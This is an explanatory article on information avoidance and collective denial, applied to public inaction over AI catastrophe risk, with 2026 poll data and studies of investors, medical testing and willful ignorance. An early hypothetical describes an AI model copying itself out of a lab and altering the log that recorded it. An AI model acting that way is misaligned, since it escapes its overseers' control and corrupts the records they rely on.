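# Information avoidance and socially organized denial of overwhelming threats

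## Forms of denial and the question of inaction

Information avoidance means choosing not to obtain, attend to or remember information that is free or easy to get. In socially organized denial, a community collectively disregards a threat it knows about, and shared norms about what to notice, feel and discuss sustain that disregard. Psychologists, economists and sociologists use these two ideas, along with several rivals, to explain why people who know of a grave danger often carry on as before. Much of the research concerns investors, patients and the public response to climate change. A newer case is the possibility that advanced AI systems will escape human control, or that people will use them to kill on a very large scale.

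In 2023 many scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *VET*, computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris's (2026) analysis of how Americans talk about AI, lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the signatories, and adds that some who signed may have meant only that the risk was above zero. The next day, people who had read the news went to work as usual, and the executives continued building AI.

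Whether any of these people were "in denial" depends on what the phrase means. In *States of Denial* (2001), the sociologist Stanley Cohen traced his interest in the subject to a winter night during his boyhood in Johannesburg in the 1950s. He looked out of his bedroom window, saw an old Zulu watchman huddled over a charcoal fire, and felt that something was wrong. He then almost certainly fell asleep. For years, this awareness came and went, sometimes disappearing for weeks or months. People, he later wrote, "react as if they do not know what they know."

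Cohen met the same thing as an adult in Israel, where he helped write a report on the torture of Palestinian detainees. Officials said that it did not happen, then that the organization behind the report was biased, then that something did happen but was not torture, and that it was justified anyway. The press reproduced drawings of the methods and liberals were uneasy, but the subject soon dropped out of conversation again, even though almost everyone had served in the army or had a relative who had. Cohen began to wonder whether, past some point, more and better information would have no effect.

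### What a person can reject

Cohen classified denials by what a person rejects. In literal denial, a person says that the threat does not exist or that the event, such as a massacre, never happened. In interpretive denial, they accept the facts but give them a harmless meaning, for example by calling torture "moderate physical pressure". In implicatory denial, they accept both the facts and their meaning but not what these require them to do. Cohen's example is a passenger who sees a mugging on the underground, recognizes it, and decides that someone else will deal with it.

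To see the difference, suppose a government testing institute reports that an unreleased AI model copied itself to a computer outside the laboratory and altered the log that would have shown the copying. The institute concludes that within a few years such systems could escape human control and cause millions of deaths, and it asks legislators to halt training of stronger models until developers can show how they would contain them.

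Suppose an institute reports that an AI model evaded its testers and copied itself, and that its successors could kill millions. A legislator who says the copying never happened, and that the institute made it up to win a larger budget, is engaged in literal denial. A second legislator accepts that the files moved and the log changed, but blames a faulty backup script and calls the event a bug rather than an escape. This is interpretive denial. A third accepts the whole report and says it is frightening, but spends the session on road funding because he assumes the defence ministry is dealing with the threat. This is implicatory denial, which is the hardest form to spot because the legislator disputes none of the facts.

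Two complications come with the scheme. Cohen worked mostly on atrocities, which have either happened or not, whereas a warning about AI is part record and part forecast. Someone who accepts the test result and rejects the forecast is an interpretive denier of the test and a literal denier of the catastrophe, so the label means little until one says which claim it applies to. Implicatory denial is also very wide. Cohen called the term a clumsy neologism and let it cover everything from a shrug to an elaborate excuse. (It fits the Norwegian townspeople whom the sociologist Kari Norgaard studied, who, as Skeptical Science's *Living in Denial in Norway* describes, accepted climate science and lived as before.)

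### Inaction without denial

Many people who do nothing visible after a warning are not denying anything. Some have not heard it. Such ignorance is usually innocent, but it can be hard to distinguish from information avoidance, which means taking care not to hear. The historian Gordon Horwitz, whom Cohen cites, interviewed villagers who had lived beside the Mauthausen concentration camp. Many had seen the smoke and heard the rumours but had not asked many questions.

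Others have heard the warning, thought about it and concluded that it is wrong. If the engineer reads the institute's logs and does find the fault in the backup script, Cohen would class the engineer's explanation as an interpretive denial, even though it is correct. Cohen explicitly accepts that some denials are statements of fact made in good faith.

Somebody may also believe the warning and put other matters first. A person nursing a dying parent has good reason to give the parent their time instead, and a malaria doctor may reasonably think their effort does more good in the clinic. This is a matter of salience, meaning how readily an issue comes to mind and how much it weighs in a choice. A person can tell a pollster that a threat is very worrying and still give it almost no salience.

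Other people believe the warning but see nothing useful to do. Cohen doesn't judge them harshly, because a newspaper reader abroad cannot stop death squads in Colombia, and stepping into a mugging might be stupid. He keeps the harsher reading for people who know what can and should be done, have the means to do it, and face no risk. Few citizens who read about AI meet that description. A legislator on the relevant committee or an executive who could slow a project down comes much closer, though both would have to give something up to act.

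Finally, some people act privately, writing to their representative, giving money or turning down a job without ever mentioning it. Cohen notes that people who are silent and passive can look indifferent from outside even when they care intensely. An observer who counts only marchers will wrongly classify all of these people as deniers.

### The case against the word

Cohen was never happy with the term "denial" and admitted that its ambiguities were "gross". He called one of them the denial paradox. Calling someone's "I didn't know" a denial assumes that the person did know, at least in part. Otherwise it is just ignorance or disagreement. The accuser is therefore making a claim about what is in another person's mind, and seldom offers evidence for it.

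An accusation of denial also includes the claim that the threat is real and calls for more than the accused is doing. In *On the concept of moral panic*, the sociologist David Garland (2008) treats denial as the opposite of moral panic. A moral panic is a reaction out of proportion to its object, and denial is the "inappropriate absence" of a reaction. Outsiders apply both labels, and the people they describe would normally reject them. Both labels also depend on some idea of what a fitting reaction would be, which the people who use them rarely spell out. Garland's best example is Philip Jenkins, a scholar who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were exaggerated and set out to show the same about child pornography on the internet. He found a great deal of it and ended up trying to raise the alarm. His choice between "panic" and "denial" changed because his estimate of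 the facts had changed.

Cohen developed the sociology of moral panics long before he wrote about denial, and critics of that work had already asked why a sociologist's judgment that the public was over-reacting should be the right one. He replied in the 2002 introduction to *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) that some claims about proportion can be checked. If about 200 people a year make bogus asylum claims, for example, then talk of a country flooded with them is exaggerated, whatever one's politics. He thought sociologists should expose both over-reaction and under-reaction. Claims about AI catastrophe are harder to check this way because there is no yearly count, but anyone who accuses others of denial or alarmism should still explain how large the threat is and what response would fit it before diagnosing their motives.

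An article in The Conversation lists labels that opposing camps in climate politics use for each other, from "flat-earth" sceptics to "alarmists", along with a proposal to call people who use the word "denier" "global warming Nazis". The review *Labeling opinions in the climate debate* finds that such polarized labels both reflect the combativeness of the debate and add to it. Pearce (2013) argues that the "denial" label fed critics' mistrust by marking them as outsiders at a time when politicians were declaring the debate over.

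In the AI debate, "denial" has come to refer to views about how capable AI is. Morris defines "AI Denial" as the view that AI is harmful, works badly and will improve slowly. Rutger Bregman's *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* likens AI denial on the left to climate denial on the right, and an essay in VentureBeat warns of "AI denial" among people who dismiss the technology's output as "slop". Someone who expects superhuman machines within three years and foresees no danger from them is not an AI denier in this sense, even though they deny the threat outright.

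The technologist Louis Rosenberg has explained AI denial as the first stage of grief. Mind Matters (2026) objected that this turns disagreement into a coping mechanism, and that Rosenberg had named no deniers. The objection is sound, even though the sceptics have been badly wrong about AI's abilities. Morris answers them without attributing their views to grief, by citing the security flaws that AI has found in widely used software and the long-standing mathematical problems it has solved.

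Cohen's three forms of denial are still useful despite these objections if one uses them only to record what a person rejects. Why the person rejects it and whether they are mistaken are separate questions.

### Motivated reasoning

The usually suspected cause of denial is motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion a person wants to reach steers their reasoning more than the evidence does. Most later work builds on the account in the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). People can approach a question with an accuracy goal, wanting the right answer whatever it is, or with a directional goal, wanting a particular answer. Under a directional goal they still build a justification. They search memory for facts and rules that favour the answer they want, assemble a case that might persuade a neutral listener, and take the result for an impartial judgment. For example,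 a student who wants to succeed at university remembers past successes more easily than failures and works out why their personality suits academic life, without noticing that the same memory could have supplied the opposite case.

People reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review of the field, add that ambiguous evidence leaves more room for wishful conclusions and everyday reality leaves less. People struggle to keep believing in their own athletic talent if every attempt to show it fails. Forecasts about AI are ambiguous, and daily life doesn't test them in this way, so they leave plenty of room for motivated reasoning on both sides. An engineer with shares in an AI company has reasons to want the danger to be small, and a campaigner whose reputation rests on the danger has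 reasons to want it to be large.

Motivated reasoning differs from information avoidance, though the two often go together. A coffee drinker who hears that a new study links coffee to ill health might avoid the information by never opening the article, or might read it and look for flaws they would have forgiven in a study praising coffee, which is motivated reasoning. Kunda's review mostly leaves out studies of which information people choose to see and focuses on what they do with information once they have it.

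Accuracy goals can have the opposite effect. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to have to justify their judgments relied less on ethnic stereotypes when grading essays. In related work by Philip Tetlock, having to justify a judgment helped only when people learned of this requirement before they saw the evidence.

Critics in the 1970s pointed out that prior beliefs could produce every result that researchers had credited to wishes. A coffee drinker who has read ten reassuring studies, for example, has good reason to doubt an eleventh that reports harm. Hutmacher and colleagues consider the problem unresolved because people tend to already believe what they want to be true, and separating the effects of the two requires experiments designed for that purpose.

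### Six explanations

Motivated reasoning is a mechanism that can feed several accounts of inaction. The literature offers six main ones.

- People avoid information about the threat because it would distress them or oblige them to do something.
- Under defensive avoidance, people see no good option, and they escape the stress of deciding by delay, by shifting responsibility to someone else or by rationalizing.
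- Shared silence, the core of socially organized denial, means that a community knows of the threat and its norms keep the subject out of ordinary talk and feeling.
- Fatalism is the belief that the outcome is settled whatever one does, which makes effort pointless.
- Rational inattention needs no fear at all: attention is limited, one person's knowledge will hardly change the outcome, and so people spend their attention where it improves their decisions more.
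- Reasoned dismissal means that people have weighed the arguments for the threat and found them weak.

Several forms of denial and reasons for inaction can apply to the same person. A schoolteacher might skip articles on AI because they spoil the evening, suspect that one teacher's vote changes nothing, say nothing in the staff room because nobody else does, and half believe that it is too late anyway. Some beliefs are hard to hold together, such as that catastrophe is certain and that the case for it is weak, although people may well drift from one to the other.

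The accounts predict different responses to alarming messages. If people are avoiding distress, a more frightening message should make them avoid the subject more, at least when it doesn't offer a response that they believe will work and feel able to carry out. The same message may make a fatalist more fatalistic and even less likely to act. Rational inattention predicts that people will listen once they learn that their own choices matter. Someone who has dismissed the threat on the arguments should change their mind only for a better argument, however frightening the delivery.

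Another question is whether people are privately worried. Shared silence requires a gap between what people think and what they say to each other. It often involves pluralistic ignorance, in which most people hold a view and wrongly think that most others do not. If the silence instead reflects dismissal or a lack of interest, asking people in private should reveal little concern.

People may dismiss a threat because of their wishes or because of the evidence. If wishes drive dismissal, those with the most to lose from believing in the threat should dismiss it most, and they should hold unwelcome evidence to a higher standard than welcome evidence of the same quality. If dismissal is reasoned, people's views should change with the evidence in either direction, even when that is inconvenient.

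## What people say about AI catastrophe and what they do

Explaining inaction on a threat requires evidence that people are worried but do little. For AI catastrophe, the evidence of worry comes from opinion polls. Most of these are American and date from the autumn of 2026, after a series of warnings, some from staff of AI companies, that AI systems could escape human control. Inaction is harder to establish, because polls measure priorities crudely and behaviour hardly at all.

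### Concern in autumn 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% of 1,202 American adults polled from 24 to 27 September were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A quarter were not concerned, including 11% who were not concerned at all. Of all respondents, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Asked to choose among four courses that American AI companies might take, 30% chose a halt to powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down.

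Among people who fear for human survival, 52% told Quinnipiac they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so.

Other polls found similar unease. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they want to slow development but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, in which 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The center's own summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), adds that eight in ten want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and about as many want it to protect workers.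 A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was jobs, and pictured driverless trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. People like him may want AI under human control without thinking about extinction.

Headlines can make such answers sound more fearful than they were. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) noted that Politico polled Americans in mid-September on the odds that AI will lead to human extinction. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently covering the same poll, reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described the result as fear in its headline, but someone who rates a risk as moderate may not feel afraid.

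Concern has risen since 2023, but not among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide between the parties in a poll of 18 to 21 September, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

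Ortutay and Sanders are right that worry about the pace of AI crosses party lines, but the growth in worry about extinction has come mainly from the left. AI became far more capable over those three years, while conservative concern moved by one point. Conservatives may have weighed the new evidence and found it unpersuasive, or each side may have taken its cue from its own politicians. The polls don't show which. Worry seems to be growing in Britain too, judging by YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published the same month.

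### Prompted and unprompted questions

Few people name AI, however, when they have to say what matters most. For Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, interviewers ask people to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country today. In September 2026, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. Only 1% gave an answer that Gallup files under "advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI. That category did not pass 1% in any month back to November 2025, the earliest month in Gallup (2026).

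Between 8 and 12 October, AP-NORC instead gave 1,119 adults a list of issues and asked which were important to their vote in the November midterm elections. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% chose AI, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living and 64% for the war with Iran.

Polls have found that AI is a priority for one American in a hundred or one in three, depending on the question. Two polls that used a question halfway between those help to explain the difference. In June, Echelon Insights (2026) gave voters a list of 16 issues and asked them to choose the biggest one facing the country, then the second biggest. The July results in Puck (2026) come from the same kind of list.

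| Poll, 2026 | What people had to do | AI | Economy | Health care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September | Name the top problem unaided | 1% (all technology) | 31% (all economic problems) | 3% |
| Echelon Insights, June | Pick the top two of 16 | 4% | 46% (cost of living) | 13% |
| Puck, July | Pick the top two of 16 | 4% | 45% (cost of living) | 13% |
| AP-NORC, in EconoTimes, October | Mark issues that matter to their vote | 35% | 85% | 69% |

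To name AI in Gallup's poll, respondents have to think of it unprompted and choose it over everything else. AP-NORC's respondents had to do neither. Echelon's question mentions AI but still requires a choice, and the share choosing AI is barely higher than in Gallup's poll. Being reminded of AI therefore seems to matter much less than not having to rank it. The comparison is loose because the firms, months and populations differ and the summer polls came before September's warnings, but the jump from 4% to 35% is far too large for these differences to explain all of it.

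The five AP-NORC figures above add up to 337%, so respondents marked more than three of those five issues on average. Gallup's answers for September add up to 133%, or about 1.3 problems per respondent. An issue that almost everyone ranks fifth will therefore score high in the AP-NORC poll but hardly appear in Gallup's.

Health care, a useful control, goes from 3% in Gallup's question to 69% on the AP-NORC list, and nobody takes this as evidence that Americans are in denial about their medical bills. So most of the gap between 1% and 35% for AI comes from the method and would appear for almost any subject. AI differs from health care in the forced choice, where health care gets 13% and AI gets 4%. Climate change looks much like AI here, with 1% in Gallup's question and 6% in both summer polls, after decades of campaigning.

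Gallup's category is also a poor measure of concern about AI. It may count too many people because it includes complaints about any technology, such as phones or social media. It may also count too few, since a worker who expects to lose a job to AI could be counted under unemployment, and someone furious that Congress has not regulated AI companies could be counted under poor leadership. The unemployment category stood at only 1% in September, so reclassifying those answers could not make AI a leading concern. The leadership category is large enough to include more answers about AI, but probably few of those people were thinking of it.

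The word "today" also affects the answers. A voter might believe that AI is the greatest danger of the next ten years and still correctly answer "inflation" when asked about the country's present problems. AP-NORC's 35% covers every reason for caring about AI, including jobs, schools and electricity bills. Neither number measures how much catastrophe matters to people, and the true figure is probably well below 35%.

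### How settled the worry is

Agreeing with a pollster is easy. The interviewer raises the subject, supplies the frightening phrase and offers "somewhat concerned" as a comfortable answer, which nearly half of the 73% who expressed concern in Quinnipiac's poll chose. A settled belief should last from month to month, survive a change of wording and persist when people have to weigh it against other priorities.

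Some of these answers are fairly consistent. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from the university's March poll despite the intervening warnings about rogue AI agents. Majorities also appear whether the question is about survival, harm by AI models or speed. The exact share depends on the wording, and a ten-point difference between two polls on extinction shouldn't be read as a change of mind.

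The polls test trade-offs less well. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards did mention a drawback, slower development, but that burden falls on companies. When AP-NORC had people rate several goals for the government, about eight in ten called human control highly important, compared with about half for promoting technological innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. President Donald Trump cites the rivalry with China as his reason for refusing to slow down, so the public has heard the main counter-argument and ranks it lower. That looks like a real preference. But none of these questions tested whether respondents would accept a personal loss for the sake of safety, such as a higher tax or the loss of a useful service.

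Most Americans seem to have a settled wish to see AI restrained, but it is much more doubtful that 73% of them have a settled belief that AI may end human life. Many who said they were "somewhat concerned" may have meant little more than that the idea did not strike them as absurd.

### Chatbots, protests and data centres

People who worry that AI may threaten human survival no doubt also use it for things like planning meals, and critics often point this out. The worry and the use are more compatible than they seem. One customer's choice does not change whether a company trains a dangerous model, so a worried user who quits gives up a convenience without making anyone safer. (A boycott by all 73% would be different, since customers help to pay for the next model, but no one can arrange that alone.) Many people also expect good things from the same technology. CBS News found optimism about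 AI's scientific advances alongside the fear, and YouGov found that many Americans expect big benefits. The 53% who think that AI will do more harm than good in their own daily lives are a better test of whether people act against their beliefs. If they use it every day anyway, convenience is a weaker justification, although an employer may leave them no choice.

Protests look small beside the polls, but crowd size is a poor measure of worry. A photograph published with the article by Ortutay and Sanders shows a small group holding signs outside New York City Hall on 5 October, before a city council hearing on AI safety, though one photograph doesn't show how large protests are elsewhere. Quinnipiac's 73% would come to nearly 200 million adults, and even a march of a million people would include only about one in 200 of them. Large turnouts come from organization, a date and a demand that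 somebody in power could meet.

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, have drawn far more resistance. EconoTimes reports that in the Quinnipiac poll 72% opposed building one in their community and 21% supported it. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said that AI faces its test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". In October, 30% of the registered voters Gallup polled called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, a large share for a subject that so few people name unprompted. The figure for the situation in Iran was 47%.

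This opposition need not have anything to do with catastrophe. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, and people may object to the bills, noise or appearance. But the case does show that people act where they can affect a decision. A planning board meets on a known evening and can reject a project, and forty angry residents may be enough to make it do so. This gives residents efficacy, the belief that a response works and that they can carry it out, whereas people who fear a misaligned superhuman system have no such meeting to attend.

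### The midterms and the president

In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the elections. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. By October, data centres had taken a prominent role in major races, according to Ortutay and Sanders. In mid-September the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen had called for the country to "pump the brakes" until it had rules in place, Common Dreams reported.

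The staff were still right about which issues mattered most to voters. In October, 84% of registered voters told the Pew Research Center that the economy was very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). Gallup found that the economy, health care and the war with Iran ranked highest (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). The Democrats won, and investors feared that the victory would slow the building of data centres, according to a Reuters report on the November fall in technology shares (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks*, 2026).

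Even a voter who cared about AI more than any other issue would have had trouble voting on it. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) likewise reports little confidence in either party to manage the technology. An issue can decide a vote only if the voter can see how the candidates differ on it. Otherwise, a worried person votes on another issue, such as health care, and the election result does not reflect the worry about AI.

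Trump's position shifted faster than the voters' priorities. The Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that on 14 September he called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax". In Cohen's terms this is literal denial, whether or not the fear is justified. On 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), he set up a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He still did not share the public's view of the remedy. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) quotes him telling foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" need careful management and that the United States opposes robust regulation of any form. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of his handling of AI.

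### Whether the gap is closing

Politicians are paying more attention than they did in the spring, and a fight over data centres now gives worried residents an outlet. Both are evidence that what people say and what they do are moving closer together. How people rank their priorities provides no such evidence. Gallup's technology category rose from below half a percent in July to 1% in August and September, but Gallup rounds its figures, so the rise could be as small as a tenth of a point. AI's share in the forced-choice polls was 4% in both June and July. Since concern about extinction has risen sharply among liberals, the gap between how worried people say they are and how high they rank the issue may even have grown.

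Little of this yet amounts to denial. The polls do rule out some simple explanations. Americans have heard of the threat, and at most the 25% who told Quinnipiac they were not concerned reject it outright, some of them for good reasons. But the 73% and the 1% come from different samples, and no pollster has observed what worried people avoid reading or refuse to discuss. Cohen's harsher judgment was hardly meant for someone like a truck driver in Minnesota who worries about AI and votes on the price of diesel.

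Part of the gap remains after these allowances. In September, 38% of Quinnipiac's respondents were very concerned about a threat to human survival, but in the summer polls only 4% ranked AI among the country's two biggest issues. Even if all of that 4% were very concerned, about nine in ten of the very concerned would still rank at least two other problems above AI. Some of them may think that the danger is years away or that their votes can't affect it. Others may prefer not to think about it.

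## Avoiding information that hurts or obliges

In the standard economic theory of information, avoiding free information about a danger can never make a person better off. Someone who learns more can still make the choice they would have made otherwise, and will switch only if the news points to something better. In *Financial Attention*, Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) note that, under this theory, nobody should deliberately avoid free information, and then cite a long list of studies in which people do.

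### Adding dread to the sum

The theory covers only what people do with information, not how it feels to have it. Economists now account for these feelings through belief-based utility, the idea that a belief can directly make a person better or worse off, whatever they do about it.

Suppose a woman has a 10% chance of having a disease, and a free test would tell her for certain whether she has it. Her dread is 1 while she is unsure, 0 if she learns that she is well, and 30 if she learns that she is ill. The test therefore raises her average dread from 1 to 3 (a tenth of 30), so she should take it only if knowing improves her decisions by more than 2 on the same scale. Since she has a one in ten chance of being ill, early treatment must benefit a sick person by more than 20 to justify the test. If the benefit is 50, the test is worth 5 on average and she should take it. If the benefit is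 only 10, the test is worth 1 and she is better off not knowing.

She makes no mistake in the second case, since she has the odds right and has weighed everything that matters to her. Her choice depends on how her dread rises with the odds. At 10% she feels only a thirtieth of the dread she would feel if she were certain, so not knowing spares her most of it. If dread rose in proportion to the odds, it would be 3 at 10%, and the test would not change her dread on average. A worrier whose dread is already 5 at 10% should take the test even when no treatment exists, because it would lower her dread on average. Gherzi, Egan and colleagues (2014), in *The Meerkat Effect*, recall an experiment in which people waiting for a painful electric shock preferred a stronger one if it shortened the wait.

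People may also avoid information to protect a belief that is more optimistic than the evidence supports. The woman may have persuaded herself that her chance is 2%, and a test result is hard to dismiss. She will then also undervalue the treatment, because she thinks she is very unlikely to need it. *Attention Utility* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues, 2025) describes both motives and adds another, that looking at bad news can hurt even when one already knows it.

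### Investors who stop looking

Investors are convenient people to study because the companies that hold their accounts record every login, and the daily news tells account holders roughly what they would find. The ostrich effect is the tendency to look at information less often when one expects it to be bad. (Real ostriches do not bury their heads. A hen on the nest presses her neck flat along the ground to blend in.)

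*The ostrich effect* (Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi, 2009) models an investor who has heard how the market did but has not yet checked her own portfolio. Looking makes the news feel stronger by a fraction α, because definite knowledge affects her more than suspicion. She also adjusts to her new wealth at once, so she feels nothing more later. If she doesn't look, she adjusts only partly, and a fraction θ of the feeling comes later. Leaving attitudes to risk aside, news worth *p* gives her (1 + α)*p* if she looks and *p* + θ*p* if she doesn't, so looking is better by (α − θ)*p*.

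With α at 0.5 and θ at 0.2, a fall of $100 feels like a loss of 150 if she looks and 120 if she doesn't, and a rise of $100 feels like a gain of 150 or 120, respectively. So she should look after a rise but not after a fall. If θ were larger than α, the pattern would reverse, and she would want to get bad news over with. Karlsson and colleagues couldn't tell from psychology alone which is larger, so they examined login records.

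Their Swedish data cover state pension accounts from January 2002 to October 2004. They excluded logins in which people changed their investments, which left about 9,800 on an average day. When the Stockholm index was 1% higher relative to its average over the previous four days, 120 to 140 more people looked at their accounts, an increase of just over 1%. The effect was stronger at Vanguard, an American investment company, between January 2006 and June 2008. The same rise in the American index was associated with 18,000 to 23,000 extra logins a day there, around 4 to 6% of the average.

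Wanting to trade does not seem to explain why people check their portfolios more in a rising market. Karlsson and colleagues had counts of both look-ups and transactions in Sweden. Look-ups still rose and fell with the index when they held the number of transactions constant (a correlation of 0.35), but transactions barely did when they held look-ups constant (0.04).

From 1.2 million Vanguard retirement accounts, Sicherman and colleagues selected 100,000 whose owners received no paper statements and tracked them through 2007 and 2008. Logins were 9.5% lower on days after the Dow Jones index had fallen. The median investor logged in on 36 days in those two years and traded on one, so most logins had little to do with trading.

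Two of their other results are hard to explain by any practical use of the information. More people logged in on both Saturday and Sunday after a good week than after a bad one, although the markets were closed and the second look could show nothing new. Investors who held only bonds looked more often when the stock market fell. Bonds often hold their value when shares drop, so the fall was relatively good news for these investors.

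Other investors do the opposite. Gherzi and colleagues followed 617 British clients of Barclays from 2004 to 2009 and found that they logged in more after the market had moved in either direction, including on weekends and when they did not trade. They called this the meerkat effect, after an animal known for its vigilance. Sicherman and colleagues reply that their sample is far larger and that some of the weekly results in the British study fit the ostrich effect. But they acknowledge that in their own data logins rose again after very large falls, and that people looked more after the Dow had lost more than roughly 3% in a day than after a flat day. Most of those days came in the crash of late 2008.

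The two groups of investors were also quite different. The Barclays clients had chosen their own shares, logged in on 37% of trading days, and were the few of more than 19,000 people invited who had completed a survey. They could act on a fall in prices, and probably enjoyed the game. Most people saving for retirement leave their funds alone. The findings fit together if people weigh the usefulness of information against its unpleasantness, and the usefulness outweighs the unpleasantness for those who are ready to act, or when the news is dramatic enough.

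### Looking away from what one already knows

An investor who doesn't log in after a market fall might be avoiding finding out how their own shares did, since these could have done better or worse than the index. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues tested whether people also avoid bad news they already know. They used the records of about 97,000 accounts at Barclays Stockbroking between 2012 and 2016, and looked at the days just after somebody had bought a share. People were about five percentage points more likely to log in if that share had risen the day before than if it had not. The difference was somewhat smaller but remained after they controlled for the market index and the rest of the portfolio. Investors could respond this way only if they already knew how the share was doing.

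Login records cannot rule out every other explanation, so the same researchers ran experiments. They asked investors to name their largest holding, emailed them its performance over the past six months, and offered money for completing a short survey about it. Investors whose share had gained were 20.8% more likely to accept than those whose share had lost. In a second experiment, doubling the payment raised participation less than having a winning rather than a losing share did. In a third, promising some people more information about the share made little difference. The investors with losing shares who declined gave up money to avoid thinking about a loss they already knew about in detail.

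Investors who had lost on a recent purchase also traded less of everything else, and the drop in logins accounted for the entire decrease. They couldn't reach the rest of their portfolio without seeing the loss.

*The Ostrich in Us* (2025) reports a similar pattern in bank accounts. People log in more than they usually do when they have more cash or have just received income. Logins drop sharply when the balance goes below zero and keep falling as the overdraft grows. Checking would probably save people the most money when they are overdrawn, and Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues cite Icelandic evidence that people could avoid substantial penalty charges by checking their accounts more often. Some of the causation may run the other way, because people who stop checking are more likely to overspend.

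### Tests that people do not take

Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable brain disorder, ends healthy life at about age 50. A genetic test predicts it perfectly, and people at risk can take it quickly and at little expense. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, found that fewer than one in ten people at risk take it before symptoms begin.

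The dread example would explain this easily if the result were useless, and no treatment stops the disease. But the result has other uses. People with confirmed Huntington's disease make different decisions about matters such as retirement, whereas untested people plan as though they do not have it. Untested people also put their own risk much lower than it is. A person who had the odds right and merely preferred uncertainty would not do that, so Oster and colleagues favour the explanation from optimism. They use a model in which people trade the comfort of a hopeful belief against the cost of the poor decisions it leads to. This fits another of their findings, that people at higher risk are likelier to take the test, since the worse the true odds, the more a person loses by planning for a long life. (Readers who need the exact estimates should also consult the correction that Oster and colleagues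 published in 2016.)

Avoidance is less extreme for most diseases. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *One in three people avoid information about their own health* describes a meta-analysis by Konstantin Offer and colleagues that pooled 92 studies with 564,497 participants in 25 countries. Nearly one in three people avoided medical information or were likely to. The rate was 41% for Alzheimer's disease, 40% for Huntington's, 32% for HIV, 29% for cancer and 24% for diabetes.

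Avoidance is highest for the diseases medicine can do least to treat, as the dread example suggests. But incurable diseases also inspire more dread, and these figures can't separate the effect of dread from the effect of limited treatment.

The overall rate of one in three probably overstates how many people avoid information out of dread. Offer and colleagues counted anything people did to prevent or delay learning potentially unwanted facts, including missing an appointment or not returning for a result. Feeling overwhelmed, doubting one's ability to handle medical decisions, fearing stigma and distrusting the medical system were among the strongest predictors of avoidance. A man who stays away from a clinic because he thinks its doctors are incompetent doubts the information rather than fearing it. The rate for Huntington's disease, however, looks too low beside the finding that over 90%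 of people at risk go untested. Some of the studies presumably asked people what they would do, and saying yes to a hypothetical test is easier than booking a real one.

### Ignorance as an excuse

Information can also be unwelcome because of what it would oblige a person to do. Willful ignorance means choosing not to find out how one's actions affect others, so as to have an excuse for acting selfishly. Most experiments on it use a game from Dana, Weber and Kuang's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007).

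One player chooses between options A and B, which determine how much that player and an anonymous recipient are paid. The chooser always gets $6 from A and $5 from B. The recipient's payment depends on which of two equally likely situations applies, and the chooser does not know which.

| Situation | Option A (chooser / recipient) | Option B (chooser / recipient) |
|---|---|---|
| Interests conflict | $6 / $1 | $5 / $5 |
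| Interests agree | $6 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

The chooser can click a button, at no cost, to find out whether the two players' interests conflict. Anyone who cares about the recipient should click, then take B if interests conflict and A if they agree. Yet 44% did not click, although many people in a separate group who knew from the start that interests conflicted had given up the dollar.

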